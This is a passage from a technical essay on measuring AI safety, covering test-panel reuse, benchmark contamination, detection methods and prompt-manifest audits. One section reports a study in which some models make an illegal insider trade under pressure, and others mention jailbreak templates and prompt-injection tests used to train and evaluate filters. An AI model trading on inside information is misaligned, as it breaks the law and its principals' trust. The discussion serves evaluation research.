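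The error bound for fixed questions does not apply to adaptive questions asked on a single panel of 335 prompts, because each new question depends on earlier results from the panel. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) states that the error from k questions fixed in advance is on the order of √(log k/n), where n is the number of prompts, while a simple adaptive strategy can produce a bias on the order of √(k/n). The adaptive bias can be larger because an analyst can combine all the candidates that happened to do well, so their chance gains add up, whereas picking the best of k candidates keeps only one candidate's gain.

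*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* demonstrates this distortion with a simulation on random data. Each item has 10,000 attributes and one of two labels unrelated to them, so no classifier can have a true accuracy above 50%. An analyst finds attributes that correlate with the label in 10,000 training items and keeps those that correlate in the same direction in 10,000 holdout items. She then builds a classifier that predicts the label by a vote of the 500 attributes with the strongest correlations. It scores over 63% on the holdout because she has already used the holdout to choose the attributes. Cross-validation, which rotates the roles of training and test data, would not solve the problem, because she would still be choosing attributes and testing the classifier on the same data.

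### The reusable holdout

The same paper's method for reusing a holdout safely is an algorithm called Thresholdout. It restricts access to the holdout but not to the training set. At the start, the analyst sets a tolerance T, a noise level σ and a budget B, which limits how many times the algorithm will reveal a score from the holdout. The algorithm works as follows:

1. It adds random noise to T to get a working threshold.
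2. The analyst submits a question in the form of a function that scores each item between 0 and 1. If the budget has run out, the algorithm refuses to answer.
3. The algorithm calculates the average score on the training set and on the holdout, and compares the gap between them with the working threshold plus fresh noise.
4. If the gap is no larger than that, the algorithm returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two averages are close.
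5. If the gap is larger, the algorithm returns the holdout average with some noise added, reduces the budget by one and draws a new working threshold.

Suppose the tolerance is 4 points and the noise is small. If a system refuses 92% of training prompts and 90% of holdout prompts, the analyst receives the answer 92%. If it refuses 97% and 88%, she receives an answer near 88%, which uses one unit of the budget. The guarantee comes from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much the answers can depend on any one item. This limit prevents the analyst from using the answers to fit her next idea closely to the holdout.

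The guarantee requires about 1.1 million holdout items to answer 20 questions within 10 points at 95% confidence, based on the constants in the paper's theorem and even with a budget of one. Fresh panels would require 6,700 items, and Thresholdout would need fewer items than fresh panels only after some 3,000 questions. The researchers say that the settings in their proof are not intended for direct use, and in their simulation looser settings prevented overfitting with 10,000 items.

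A panel of 100 prompts would still be far too small. With 100 training prompts, 100 holdout prompts and a true rate of 50%, chance would produce a gap of more than 4 points between the two sets over half the time, and the budget would soon run out.

*The Generic Holdout* (Nakkiran and Błasiok, 2018) proposes a simpler rule for researchers who only want to confirm one or a few claims, in which the holdout returns only "true" or "false". As long as every answer is "false", the researcher tests the same claims she could have listed in advance by assuming that each would fail. The rule therefore needs far less held-out data, and it can work on a small panel if the pass mark is strict. Suppose a researcher wants to show that a system refuses more than 70% of requests and requires at least 90 refusals on 100 prompts. A false claim then has at most a 0.03% chance of passing, so even 20 false claims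 in a row have less than a 1% chance of producing a false pass. But a pass does not give an unbiased estimate of the refusal rate, so Nakkiran and Błasiok advise keeping another holdout for that.

### Why image benchmarks survived years of reuse

Researchers have reused the main image-classification benchmarks for years without the damage that the adaptive theory allows. Mania and colleagues cite a study in which Recht and colleagues followed the original procedures to build new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10. Models generally scored lower on the new sets, but those that did better on the old sets also did better on the new ones, and there was little or no sign of overfitting from reuse. Yadav and Bottou likewise found no overfitting on a new test set for MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits.

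Mania and colleagues explain this partly by the similarity between models. They compared 66 ImageNet models in pairs. On average, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images, versus the 62% expected if their mistakes were independent. Similar models tend to get the same images right by chance, so testing another one adds little risk of a misleading score. With 50,000 test images, the standard calculation allows about 257,000 models, fixed in advance, to be tested with at least a 95% probability that every model's measured accuracy is within one percentage point of its true accuracy. Accounting for similarity raises that number about fourfold.

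They expect other explanations to contribute as well. Blum and Hardt argued that overfitting is slower when researchers only check whether they have beaten the previous best model. Feldman and colleagues found evidence that having many possible labels also protects a benchmark. A refusal test probably gets little of that second protection, because it usually has only two outcomes.

### Panels of a few dozen prompts

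The selection formula can be used to estimate how much of the image benchmarks' resilience comes from the models' similarity and how much from the number of images. At the 66 models' average accuracy of 75.6%, agreement on 85% of images corresponds to a correlation of about 0.6 between their errors, which reduces the selection excess by a little over a third. If all 66 had the same true accuracy, the highest score would exceed it by about 0.3 points on 50,000 images. On 60 prompts, with the same accuracy and similarity, the excess would be about 8 points. Even for one such model, a 60-prompt panel is too small to give a score within 10 points of its true accuracy with 95% probability.

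Very high agreement between systems can make reusing a test look safer than it is. Mania and colleagues also examined CIFAR-10 models from an automated search and found an average agreement of 97.5%. But these models were right about 97% of the time, so most of that agreement was inevitable, and the correlation between their errors was again only about 0.6. Rewritten instructions for language models are no more similar in their errors. In Hu and Tang's experiments, 44% to 60% of the error variance was not shared between candidates, so similarity reduced the excess by only a quarter to a third.

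Their loops also provide a direct test of reuse on small panels. In a study with a plan fixed in advance, the final instruction's score on the selection set exceeded its held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 points when the loop reused the same 16 questions throughout, and by 1 to 5 points with 256 questions. In a further analysis that subtracted the starting instruction's error, the excess was 13.6 points with 16 questions, 7.2 with 64 and 1.7 with 256. The tasks were question classification, bank customers' queries and school mathematics, so the exact figures may not apply to refusal. Still, the effect comes from sampling error, which affects any panel of this size. The benchmarks' record therefore gives little reason to trust a panel of a few dozen prompts that has guided repeated choices.

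Two things can make the bias smaller in safety work. First, scores vary less when the true rate is near 0% or 100%. With a true refusal rate of 95%, a score on 60 prompts has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, compared with 6.5 at 50%. Second, the bias may grow more slowly as selection is repeated, because an instruction that won by luck is harder for later ones to beat. Hu and Tang found that the gains from later rewrites were overstated by less than their model predicted for fresh questions. This is consistent with such a slowdown, though they did not isolate the cause.

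Researchers can choose well and still report an inflated score, because picking the luckiest of several equally good settings does no harm. In Hu and Tang's study, larger selection sets led to better final instructions on the classification task but not on mathematics, and stricter rules for accepting a rewrite did not beat the simple rule over whole runs. Correcting the reported gain was easier. Scoring the starting and current instructions on 64 questions not used in selection removed the average bias, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

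## Safety test prompts in training data

A researcher who uses a panel to choose a setting can record having done so. Exposure to the panel's prompts in training is harder to trace, because it often happens before the evaluator receives the model, in data the evaluator cannot see. Exposure does not always make the model look better.

### How test prompts get into training

Most safety test sets are public. Anyone can download AdvBench or XSTest, and papers, code repositories and discussions of jailbreaks reprint many of their prompts. A developer who gathers web text for pretraining, the first and largest stage of a model's training, can therefore collect test prompts by accident.

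General web text may not be the main source, though. In *How Much Is Left Matters*, Anand (2026) searched the training corpus of OLMo 2, an open model, for 15-word passages from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark. Of the 346 problems long enough to search for, 183 (53%) had a match in the full corpus, but only 8% had one in a large collection of web text. Most of the matches were in data that developers had gathered to teach mathematics. Safety data may well follow the same pattern. The safety corpus in *Similar Models Learn Differently* overlapped far more with BeaverTails than with AdvBench, and it drew partly on BeaverTails.

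Test prompts can also enter training data through logs of real conversations. WildChat, for example, is a public collection of users' exchanges with ChatGPT that developers can use for fine-tuning. Some users test chatbots by pasting in published jailbreaks and benchmark questions, so a log can contain test prompts along with the chatbot's refusals or harmful answers. User messages can also become a benchmark. ToxicChat, a test set of real users' messages to a chatbot, is one of the sources of the safety corpus in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, and 3.2% of its rows overlapped with the training data of *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, the filter for malicious prompts.

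Researchers sometimes train on a test set deliberately. In *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained models to stop refusing harmless requests that sound dangerous. They used 250 safe XSTest prompts in training and then measured compliance on XSTest's 250 safe prompts. They call this an in-distribution test because of the overlap, and they also report results on four other test sets. The paper labels the test clearly, but someone copying the XSTest scores into a comparison with other methods could easily leave the label out.

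Developers also make synthetic data from existing prompts. The training data for *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* includes 47,421 rows made by disguising the text of other rows, for example by swapping keyboard layouts or inserting symbols, and 19,398 rows made by wrapping harmful requests in jailbreak templates. Some of the disguised rows started as items from a Russian test of prompt injection, an attack that tries to override a system's instructions. A single test item can become several training rows this way, and a search for the original wording might find none of them.

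### How much exposure can move a score

Suppose a model has seen a share c of a panel's prompts in training. It refuses a fraction s of the prompts it has seen and a fraction u of the others. Its measured refusal rate is cs + (1 − c)u, which exceeds u by

inflation = c × (s − u)

If a model has seen 20% of the prompts and refuses 95% of those but only 75% of the rest, its measured refusal rate is 79%, which is 4 points higher than its rate on unseen prompts. This inflation equals the share of prompts the model has seen multiplied by the difference between the two refusal rates. That difference cannot exceed 100 points, so the inflation in percentage points cannot exceed the percentage of prompts seen. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, 2 of 520 AdvBench prompts were exposed, which could raise the AdvBench refusal rate by at most 0.4 points. For BeaverTails, 196 of 1,000 prompts were exposed,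 which could raise the rate by almost 20 points.

The formula assumes that, without exposure, the model would have refused the exposed prompts as often as the others. This is reasonable if exposure is unrelated to difficulty, but otherwise the result can be badly wrong. Suppose the exposed fifth are the hardest prompts on the panel. Without exposure, the model would refuse 50% of them and 85% of the rest, for a true rate of 78%. Exposure raises its refusal rate on the hard prompts to 100%, so the measured rate is 88%. The formula gives an inflation of 0.2 × (100 − 85) = 3 points, but the actual inflation is 10 points. Dropping the exposed prompts gives a rate of 85%, which is still 7 points too high.

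The formula can also show inflation where there is none. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* caught 80.6% of the attacks in S-Eval, a public benchmark. About a tenth of that test overlapped with its training data, all in one family of attacks whose jailbreak wrappers appear word for word in the training corpus. The filter caught 99.6% of that family and 78.4% of the other attacks, so the formula gives an inflation of about 2 points. But a filter that had never seen the wrappers might also catch that family easily, in which case exposure explains little of the gap between the two rates.

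### Why exposure can raise or lower a score

Training on the prompts from a test of harmful requests tends to raise a model's score if the training examples contained refusals and to lower it if they contained compliant answers. The effects are reversed on a test of over-refusal, such as the safe half of XSTest.

The format of a training example can matter as much as its content. In *CleanScore*, Opoku and Banahene (2026) deliberately trained a small model on 100 randomly chosen questions from ARC, a multiple-choice science test, and compared its accuracy on them with its accuracy on 100 questions they had left out. In one run, each training example listed the options and ended with the letter of the correct answer. The test showed no list and instead scored each option by the probability the model assigned to its text as a continuation of the question. The model had learned to favour whichever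 option came first, and its accuracy fell by 18 points on the leaked questions but rose by 4 on the others.

The researchers then repeated the run with the same model, questions and training settings, but followed each question with the text of its correct answer. The leaked questions gained 49 points relative to the others. Because the researchers chose the leaked questions at random and changed only the format between runs, this is strong evidence that exposure caused both effects. The experiment tested only one small model on a science test, but exposure could distort a refusal test in a similar way if, for instance, the training data contained a harmful request in a classification exercise that ended with the word "unsafe".

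Results from Lu and colleagues suggest that the size of the effect also depends on the training method. They compared ordinary safety fine-tuning with two variants that used XSTest prompts. One added the prompts to the fine-tuning data. The other began with a contrastive stage, which trained the model to represent XSTest's harmless prompts differently from harmful ones. The table shows how many percentage points higher compliance was with each variant than with ordinary safety fine-tuning.

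| Model | Use of XSTest prompts | Gain on XSTest | Average gain on four other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Added to fine-tuning | 2 | 0.0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | Contrastive stage | 25 | 10.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Added to fine-tuning | 8 | 5.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Contrastive stage | 27 | 16.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Added to fine-tuning | 5 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Contrastive stage | 14 | 9.8 |

Even after fine-tuning that included XSTest prompts, the models complied with only 74% to 84% of the test prompts, so exposure does not guarantee a perfect score. A gain of 2 points is 5 prompts out of 250, which could easily be chance. The contrastive stage helped more on every set, but its gain on XSTest was 4 to 14 points larger than its average gain elsewhere. Familiarity with the XSTest prompts is a natural explanation, though XSTest may also have been easier to improve for other reasons. The gains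 on the other four sets are a better guide to how the method would do on new requests.

### When the effect depends on later training

Exposure can also have a delayed effect. *Similar Models Learn Differently* gave copies of one partly trained model different text for a final 500 million tokens, or word fragments. One copy was trained on general web text and another on safety text, which included harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies and critiques of those replies. Both copies then received the same fine-tuning, which taught them to refuse, and the same preference training, which rewards responses that a judge prefers.

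After fine-tuning, the safety-text model refused harmful requests about as often as the web-text model (88.2% against 89.5%). But its refusal rate fell less during preference training, by an average of 24.0 points across three tests compared with 32.2. The reversal was clearer in a similar experiment on Pythia, another open model. There the safety-text model started lower, at 79.6% against 84.3%, mainly because of BeaverTails, the test that overlapped most with its training text. After preference training it was higher, at 69.1% against 59.0%. Whether the safety text appeared to lower or raise refusal could therefore depend on whether an evaluator tested before or after preference training.

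Most of this effect cannot come from memorised test prompts. The advantage was 16.2 points on XSTest's unsafe prompts and 3.3 on AdvBench, even though both sets barely overlapped with the safety text. Removing the overlapping prompts reduced the average advantage from 9.1 points to 8.2. That drop is consistent with exposure, but the experiment tested the effect of the kind of text in the final window, not of individual prompts. The researchers could compare the two models on the 196 overlapping BeaverTails prompts and on the other 804. If the safety-text model's advantage were much larger on the 196, exposure would be a likely cause.

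### Overlap with little visible effect

In some cases, removing exposed prompts barely changes the score. The training data for *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* overlapped with 21.3% of the test prompts in Aegis-2.0, a set for testing safety filters. When the researchers removed 199 exact matches from the 1,964 prompts, F1 went from 0.8229 to 0.8230. F1 combines the share of harmful prompts that the filter catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. A broader cut of 394 prompts that shared at least half their wording with training text lowered F1 to 0.809.

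This means that the score did not depend much on those prompts, but exposure may still have had an effect. The filter might have classified the 199 prompts correctly anyway. Or they might have been harder than average, and exposure only raised performance on them to the level of the rest. Training on them could also have improved performance on similar prompts that stayed in the test. All three would produce much the same result, and the researchers could only tell them apart by retraining the filter without the overlapping prompts.

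The Russian prompt-injection test is even harder to interpret. At least 27.1% of it overlapped with the training data, and the filter missed only 4 of its 4,417 attacks, so removing any group of prompts would leave the score almost unchanged. The researchers rightly decline to treat it as an independent estimate of performance on new attacks. The filter caught 88% of the same attacks translated into English, a drop of 12 points. Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B, a filter of the same size, had a 16-point gap in the same direction, so differences between the languages, rather than memorised Russian prompts, could account for both gaps.

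### More violations near a published prompt

Exposure could also make a model look less safe than it is. Aithos' *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* uses a well-known scenario, first published in November 2023, in which an AI model is under pressure to trade shares on inside information. The researchers wrote 200 variants with the same meaning, 50 at each of four lengths: much shorter than the original, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer. They ran each prompt 100 times on each of eight models and recorded how often the model made the illegal trade.

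Qwen 3 made the trade in about 31% of runs on the published prompt, but almost never on the much shorter variants and rarely on the much longer ones. LLaMA 3.3 made it in over 85% of runs on the published prompt and almost never on the much shorter variants. Its reported violation rate on longer variants is inconsistent, near zero in one passage and high in another. Claude Sonnet 4 never made the trade on any version. Aithos suggests that Qwen 3 and LLaMA 3.3 may have seen the published prompt in training, which could have made them more sensitive to that scenario. This is possible because text about the scenario often describes a model making the trade, and a model trained on such text might learn to continue the story in the same way.

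The study offers only weak evidence for this explanation. The researchers did not examine any training data, and Claude Haiku 3, which should not have seen the prompt, also made the trade most often on the original and on variants of similar length. Qwen 3's violation rate was about as high on variants of similar length as on the original, so length or structure might explain its results just as well. Selection is another possible explanation, because researchers tend to publish a scenario when it produces a striking failure, as this one did with GPT-4. If they choose the most effective of several wordings, the published one will usually produce more violations than its paraphrases, even in a model that has never seen it. The 100 runs do not rule out selection, because they give a precise violation rate for one published prompt but include no others for comparison.

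A better test would be to train two copies of a model, one with the published prompt in its training data and one without it, and compare them on the original prompt and the variants. Outsiders can rarely do this for a large commercial model, so they have to look for signs of exposure in the finished model.

### Rewriting the test items

One approach is to check whether a model does better on a published test item than on rewritten versions of it. For each item i, an auditor writes K new versions with the same meaning and correct answer, and calculates

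Dᵢ = score on the original − average score on the K rewrites

The average of Dᵢ over all items is the public-form advantage. A positive value could mean that the model has seen the originals, or that the rewrites are harder or less natural. Another research group found that models with no known exposure to HellaSwag, a test of completing everyday descriptions, scored about 21 points higher on the originals than on paraphrases.

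Opoku and Banahene address this with a control bank of new, unpublished items. Each control item also has a first version and two rewrites, so the gap between the scores on the first version and on the rewrites shows how much rewriting alone changes the score. The auditor can then subtract this control gap from the public-form advantage. This assumes that rewriting has a similar effect on the benchmark and on the control bank, so Opoku and Banahene allow for a difference of up to ρ, which they set at 2 points for their main results. If the advantage lies between L and U, and the control gap between L′ and U′, then the effect of exposure lies between L − U′ − ρ and U − L′ + ρ.

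These limits can be far apart. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, OLMo-2-7B had an advantage of 1.5 ± 4.5 points and a control gap of 1.7 ± 8.1 points. The effect of exposure could therefore be from about −15 to +14 points, and the paper's stricter intervals are wider still. Most of that uncertainty comes from the control bank, which had only 60 items.

The researchers audited five open models on 200 problems each from GSM8K and ARC. The advantage ranged from −2.5 to +4.5 points, and no result met their standard for claiming contamination. However, the audit would have missed most moderate effects. When they simulated audits with a true advantage of 10 points, 5% were flagged on GSM8K and 11% on ARC. With 800 problems and 200 control items, the rates rose to 58% and 87%. Safety panels are often much smaller than this.

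A larger audit would still miss any benefit of exposure that carries over to the rewrites. To measure this benefit, Opoku and Banahene trained four small models, four times each, on 100 of the 200 GSM8K problems and compared their results on those problems with their results on the other 100. On average, exposure raised scores on the leaked problems by 25 points in their original wording and by 19 points in rewrites that the models had never seen. The audit can detect only the 6-point difference, so it misses about 76% of the effect (uncertainty range 50% to 113%). One model gained more on the rewrites than on the originals, so the audit would have suggested that it had not seen the problems.

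Rewriting a question can also leave the memorised part intact. In the ARC run that raised accuracy by 49 points, the model gained 51 points on rewritten questions that kept the original answer options, and 24 points when the researchers rewrote the options as well.

These figures come from mathematics and science questions, and refusals may not transfer between wordings at the same rate. But the method shows that the insider-trading study, which compared a published prompt with rewrites, lacked a control for the effect of rewriting. A suitable control would be a private scenario, chosen like the published one for the number of violations it produced, with its own rewrites. If violations fell just as sharply on those rewrites, exposure would not be needed to explain the pattern.

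### Asking the model to finish a prompt

Another test gives a model the first part of a benchmark item and checks whether it reproduces the rest. An exact continuation suggests the model has memorised the item, but the ending may also be easy to guess. Anand measured how often models guess the ending by testing seven open models on 60 competition problems from 2025 and 2026. Half were published after all seven models, and most of the rest were new to at least the older models. He gave the models 40%, 60% or 80% of each problem and counted a match if the continuation was identical to the original or, under a looser rule, very similar.

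When given the first 40% or 60% of a problem, no model reproduced the rest exactly. At 80%, models did so in 8.6% of continuations, often because the only missing text was a standard ending such as "Find m+n". The looser rule already gave false alarms at 60%, on 2.1% of problems overall and 6.7% for one model. On MATH-500, the same rule flagged Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 31.5% of problems with at most eight words missing but only 5.5% of those with at least 25 missing.

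Anand therefore recommends giving the model no more than 60% of an item and leaving at least 15 words to complete. An item needs at least 38 words to meet that minimum if the model is given 60% of it, and at least 25 if the model is given 40%. This rules out many safety prompts, which are often a single sentence. A request such as "How to kill a python process" would leave only two or three words after a 60% cut, and a model could guess them from general knowledge of computers. The test is better suited to long scenarios and jailbreak templates, although a chat model might decline to continue a harmful one, which would look like a lack of exposure.

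The test can also miss real exposure. An earlier study found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly when given the first 60% of each. DeepSeek fine-tuned that model to make one of its own, which showed almost no recall that other model families did not share. The fine-tuned model may have lost the ability to recite the problems while keeping some benefit of the exposure, though Anand did not test this directly. For Olmo 3, he used the training corpus of its predecessor as a guide and found that the test flagged 1 of 28 problems that appeared in general web text and 16 of 163 that appeared in neither of the corpora he searched. If the test were detecting exposure, it should have flagged a larger share of the first group.

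Comparing a model with models from other families helps to distinguish memorised endings from guessable ones, which all the models should be able to guess. On MATH-500, this comparison gave clear evidence of memorisation by the Qwen2.5 models. But it works only if the other families have not memorised the same items, which is doubtful for a test set as widely copied as AdvBench.

### Putting known test items into training

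A developer, unlike an outsider, can deliberately add some test items to the training data, which Wei, Li and colleagues (2026) call spiking in *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data*. Because the developer knows which items were added and how often, she can see how exposure affects the model and use that to estimate which other items it has seen.

The researchers tested the idea on pairs of models from a suite called Hubble. Both models in a pair had the same training, except that one was also trained on items from five benchmarks, with each item repeated between 1 and 256 times. Hubble's developers assigned the number of repetitions at random and held some items out completely. The unexposed model's score is an estimate of what the other would have scored without the test items. Most studies of safety prompts lack this comparison.

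Exposure is much easier to detect when an item is repeated in training. The researchers tried several standard methods for predicting whether an item was in a model's training data, most of which use the probability the model assigns to its text. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, these methods did little better than guessing for items that had appeared once. Given one exposed item and one unexposed item, they ranked the exposed one higher 53% to 56% of the time. This rose to 68% to 79% for items repeated 16 times, and to 97% or more for items repeated at least 64 times. A single copy of a test prompt in a large corpus may therefore be impossible to detect from the model's behaviour, though it may also have little effect on the score.

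To correct a score, Wei and colleagues combine two predictions for each item: pᵢ, the probability that the model has seen it, and qᵢ, the probability that the model would have got it right without exposure. If yᵢ is the observed result, either 0 or 1, the corrected score is

(1/n) Σ [pᵢqᵢ + (1 − pᵢ)yᵢ]

The formula keeps the observed result when the model has probably not seen an item, and otherwise mostly uses the prediction. On the panel whose hardest fifth was exposed, perfect predictions would give 0.2 × 50 + 0.8 × 85 = 78%, the true rate, while dropping the exposed prompts gave 85%. In the paper's simulations too, dropping items worked well when exposure was random but failed when harder items were more likely to have been exposed.

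Real predictions are less reliable, especially qᵢ. When the exposed MMLU questions were hard, the average error in predicted accuracy ranged from about 2 to 22 points, depending on which other model supplied the prediction. This could be a bigger problem for refusal, because developers have different policies on borderline requests, so one company's model may not predict well how another's would have responded.

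Spiking also uses up test items, since a prompt the developer adds to the training data is no longer held out for that model. The loss may be small, because Wei and colleagues report that the simpler predictors of exposure need no more than 10 examples and that Wikipedia passages can often replace test items. If such substitutes also work for safety prompts, a developer could calibrate the method without using up any of those prompts. But the experiments used knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, and a refusal test would also need spiked examples in a format that affects refusal, as the failed ARC run shows.

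### What developers disclose

These methods all give indirect evidence of something a developer could check by comparing its training data with the test set. That comparison can find a prompt that appeared only once, even if the model cannot recite it. It can also show what reply the training data paired with the prompt, which largely determines whether exposure would raise or lower the score. These advantages are the main reason to ask developers to report how much their training data overlaps with the tests they cite.

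Disclosure in 2026 is uneven. Olmo 3's training data is public, so anyone can search it. According to Anand, its developers removed benchmark matches from the later stages of training but not from pretraining. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* reports overlap rates and rescored results, but its training data, its own test sets and the evaluation code are private. Readers can see that the Russian injection score is suspect, but they cannot repeat the audit. The same paper marks the Aegis-2.0 scores of a rival filter from Nvidia, because that filter's training data derives partly from Aegis-2.0 and overlaps with its test portions. Opoku and Banahene point out that nobody outside the company can inspect the training data of most closed models.

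Companies have understandable reasons to keep their training data private, including competition and copyright disputes, but they can report overlap without revealing much of it. For each test set, a developer could state how many prompts appeared in pretraining and how many in fine-tuning, how it searched for matches, and how many of the matching prompts came with a refusal, a compliant answer or no answer. It could also report separate scores for matching and non-matching prompts. Readers would still have to trust the developer's search, and a narrow search can understate the overlap. The search for *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*, for instance, covered one language at a time and found only 0.07% overlap with the English injection test, even though that test contains the same attacks as the Russian one, in translation.

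## Comparing prompt records to find overlap

An overlap figure depends on which prompt lists the auditor compared and what counted as a match. In a manifest audit, the auditor states both choices. The audit requires prompt records but no access to the model, and a short program can do most of the comparison.

### The steps of a manifest audit

1. List every use of prompts that could have influenced the result, including training, fitting, selection, earlier measurements and abandoned pilots.
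2. For each use, recover the exact prompts from the run logs.
3. Put every prompt in canonical form.
4. Hash the canonical form to get the prompt's fingerprint.
5. Look for fingerprints that occur more than once, both within each set and between every pair of sets.
6. Classify each overlap by the roles the prompt played.

Pilots belong on the list because their prompts can influence the final score even if no pilot results appear in the paper. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, the study of training on insecure code, dropped three categories of prompt from its test panel because they had produced no misaligned answers in a pilot. Zhang and colleagues took the layer and strength of the edit in their main REACT model from an early pilot.

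The audit should use run logs, which record the prompts the model received, because a paper's description of its prompts is seldom exact enough to identify overlap. For example, "200 prompts from HarmBench" does not specify which 200, and the prompt file may have changed since the run.

Zhang and colleagues used three clean-up rules to produce the canonical form. Unicode NFKC normalisation replaces variant characters, such as a full-width question mark, with standard ones. Case folding removes the difference between capital and small letters. Whitespace collapse turns any run of spaces, tabs or line breaks into one space. These rules do not convert curly apostrophes into straight ones, so a prompt copied from a typeset PDF may fail to match the original. They can also merge prompts with different meanings, because NFKC turns 10² into 102 and case folding turns "Polish" into "polish". The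 auditor should keep the original text and read it before accepting a match.

Files also structure prompts differently. One may have a field for the question, while another contains a whole conversation. *Arya Forge* (Bhatnagar and Marla, 2026) describes an audit of financial training data that aligns these formats before matching. The audit keeps numbers and earlier turns of a conversation, since changing either can change the request.

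The hash function SHA-256 turns text of any length into a 64-character string called a hash. Identical texts always produce the same hash, and different texts practically never do, so a computer can compare millions of prompts quickly. A developer could publish the hashes of its training prompts instead of the prompts themselves, although anyone who guessed a prompt could check whether it was on the list.

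A group of k sets has k(k − 1)/2 pairs to compare, so seven sets have 21. Comparing only training sets with test sets would miss prompts that two test sets share.

### Deciding what counts as one prompt

The number of overlaps also depends on what the auditor hashes. In *Wrong Design Intent Is Worse Than Never Conditioning*, Xiao (2026) tested a model that completes programs for computer-aided design. After removing items that matched the training data, Xiao had 9,442 test items with separate source records. Hashing the program made from each record showed that there were only 4,641 distinct programs.

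Xiao drew 400 of these programs for the main test, but some had the same opening and description, so the model received only 298 distinct inputs. When every program was counted, a wrong description made the model perform significantly worse than a model trained without descriptions in all six comparisons, but this fell to five when each distinct input was counted once. Xiao also compared the 400 programs with the 38 analysed in an earlier, smaller test and found only 2 in common, so the later test is largely new evidence.

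In a refusal test, the choice is usually between hashing the plain request and the full text sent to the model. Recording both hashes lets an auditor find a request even when a jailbreak template surrounds it.

### A manifest of six prompts

For each prompt, a manifest should give at least its fingerprint, family, upstream source and version, and role, plus the date the set was frozen and the runs that used it. Suppose the group with the 200-prompt file also wants to measure needless refusals and has this small manifest of harmless prompts. Letters stand in for the 64-character fingerprints.

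| | Prompt in the log | Fingerprint | Family | Source | Role | Frozen | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | How do I boil an egg? | A | Egg | Cooking v1 | Training | 3 Feb | T1 |
| 2 | What's a good name for a cat? | B | Cat | Pets v1 | Training | 3 Feb | T1 |
| 3 | how do i boil an egg? | A | Egg | Cooking v2 | Selection | 10 Mar | S1, S2 |
| 4 | Suggest a name for a cat. | C | Cat | Pets v1 | Selection | 10 Mar | S1, S2 |
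| 5 | WHAT'S A GOOD NAME FOR A CAT？ | B | Cat | User log v1 | Test | 2 May | E1 |
| 6 | Why is the sky blue? | D | Sky | Science v1 | Test | 2 May | E1 |

Hashing the raw text would give six different fingerprints and no overlap. In canonical form, the six prompts have only four fingerprints. Comparing the three sets gives these results:

- Training and selection share fingerprint A. The group chose its setting partly on a prompt the model had already seen, so the setting may suit familiar prompts better than new ones.
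- Training and test share fingerprint B. The model's answer to prompt 5 is weak evidence about how it treats new requests.
- Selection and test share no fingerprint, but prompts 4 and 5 belong to the same family. The audit can report this only because someone recorded the family, since hashing cannot recognise a paraphrase.

Prompt 6 appears to be unused. But suppose an old log shows that the group used it to choose a setting in an abandoned pilot. The manifest would then need a seventh row to record that use. Selection and test would also share a fingerprint, so neither test prompt would be fully held out.

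Published manifests can be more detailed. *Beyond Plausible Prediction* introduces SafeWebWorld, a benchmark that tests whether models can judge which actions on the web are safe. Each of its 34,000 records includes a hash of the exact input, identifiers for groups of related records, the source dataset, the item's original identifier in that dataset, the template and the split. The models do not see this information. To trace later exposures, an auditor would also need to know which runs used a record, but the published list of fields does not include this.

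Recording how each entry was verified also helps. The persona-subspace study does this for its numerical results and lists 2,081 of the 3,829 entries as never recomputed. A prompt manifest could similarly note whether text was copied from a log or reconstructed from memory or a paper.

Publishing a hash of the whole file on the freeze date lets others check later that nobody has changed the file since. The script that removes 40 development prompts from StrongREJECT for REACT records the exclusion list and the hashes of the input file and the resulting set, so anyone with the script can rebuild the set and check it. Bhatnagar and Marla warn that someone who can replace both a file and its recorded hash can make the two match, so the group should keep a copy of the hash where its own members cannot edit it.

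### A map of shared test panels

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* includes an audit of its own test panels, which the paper calls batteries. The researcher compared the row identifiers in each panel. Each row pairs a question with one misaligned and one aligned answer, and the same question can appear in up to three rows with different answers.

| Measurement | Rows | Distinct questions | Overlap with the first panel |
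|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the first training step | 195 | 75 | – |
| Attempts to remove misalignment | 195 | 75 | All rows |
| Effect of spreading bad data over more domains | 134 | 52 | All rows |
| Judged free answers | – | 83 | 75 questions |

The researcher made the 134-row panel by removing 61 rows that touched on the subjects of the training data. The free answers came from the same 75 questions plus 8 from an earlier study. The first three panels add up to 524 rows but contain only 195 distinct rows and 75 distinct questions, so the paper gives no overall total of prompts.

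When two of its measurements agree, the paper calls them "confirmations on a shared battery, not replications." The agreement still suggests that the finding does not depend on a single way of measuring it.

Comparing identifiers works here because the panels share the same rows. It could fail in a study that divided the rows into separate panels, because repeats of the same question have different identifiers. Two panels might then contain the same questions but have no identifiers in common. Comparing fingerprints of the question text would reveal the overlap.

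The researcher also hashed the result files and found that ten of them, containing 7,000 judged answers, were stored in two parts of the project. Counting them twice would have raised the total from 93,010 judged answers to 100,010. The duplication would have been hard to spot from the reported rates because the two parts summarised the answers differently. At one setting, the same 700 answers gave a misalignment rate of 45.4% under one set of counting rules and 58.3% under another.

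### Overlap between training sets and between test sets

The REACT audit covers five sets of prompts. The edit's direction comes from responses to 170 prompts. Another 900 prompts were for a gate, a small classifier that determines whether to apply the edit. The three test sets are 273 prompts from StrongREJECT, the pool of 450 derived from SORRY-Bench, and Benign-500. The table groups the ten possible pairs of sets by what Zhang and colleagues found with the three clean-up rules.

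| Sets compared | Number of pairs | Prompts in common |
|---|---|---|
| Direction set and gate set | 1 | 88 |
| Either of those and any test set | 6 | None in any pair |
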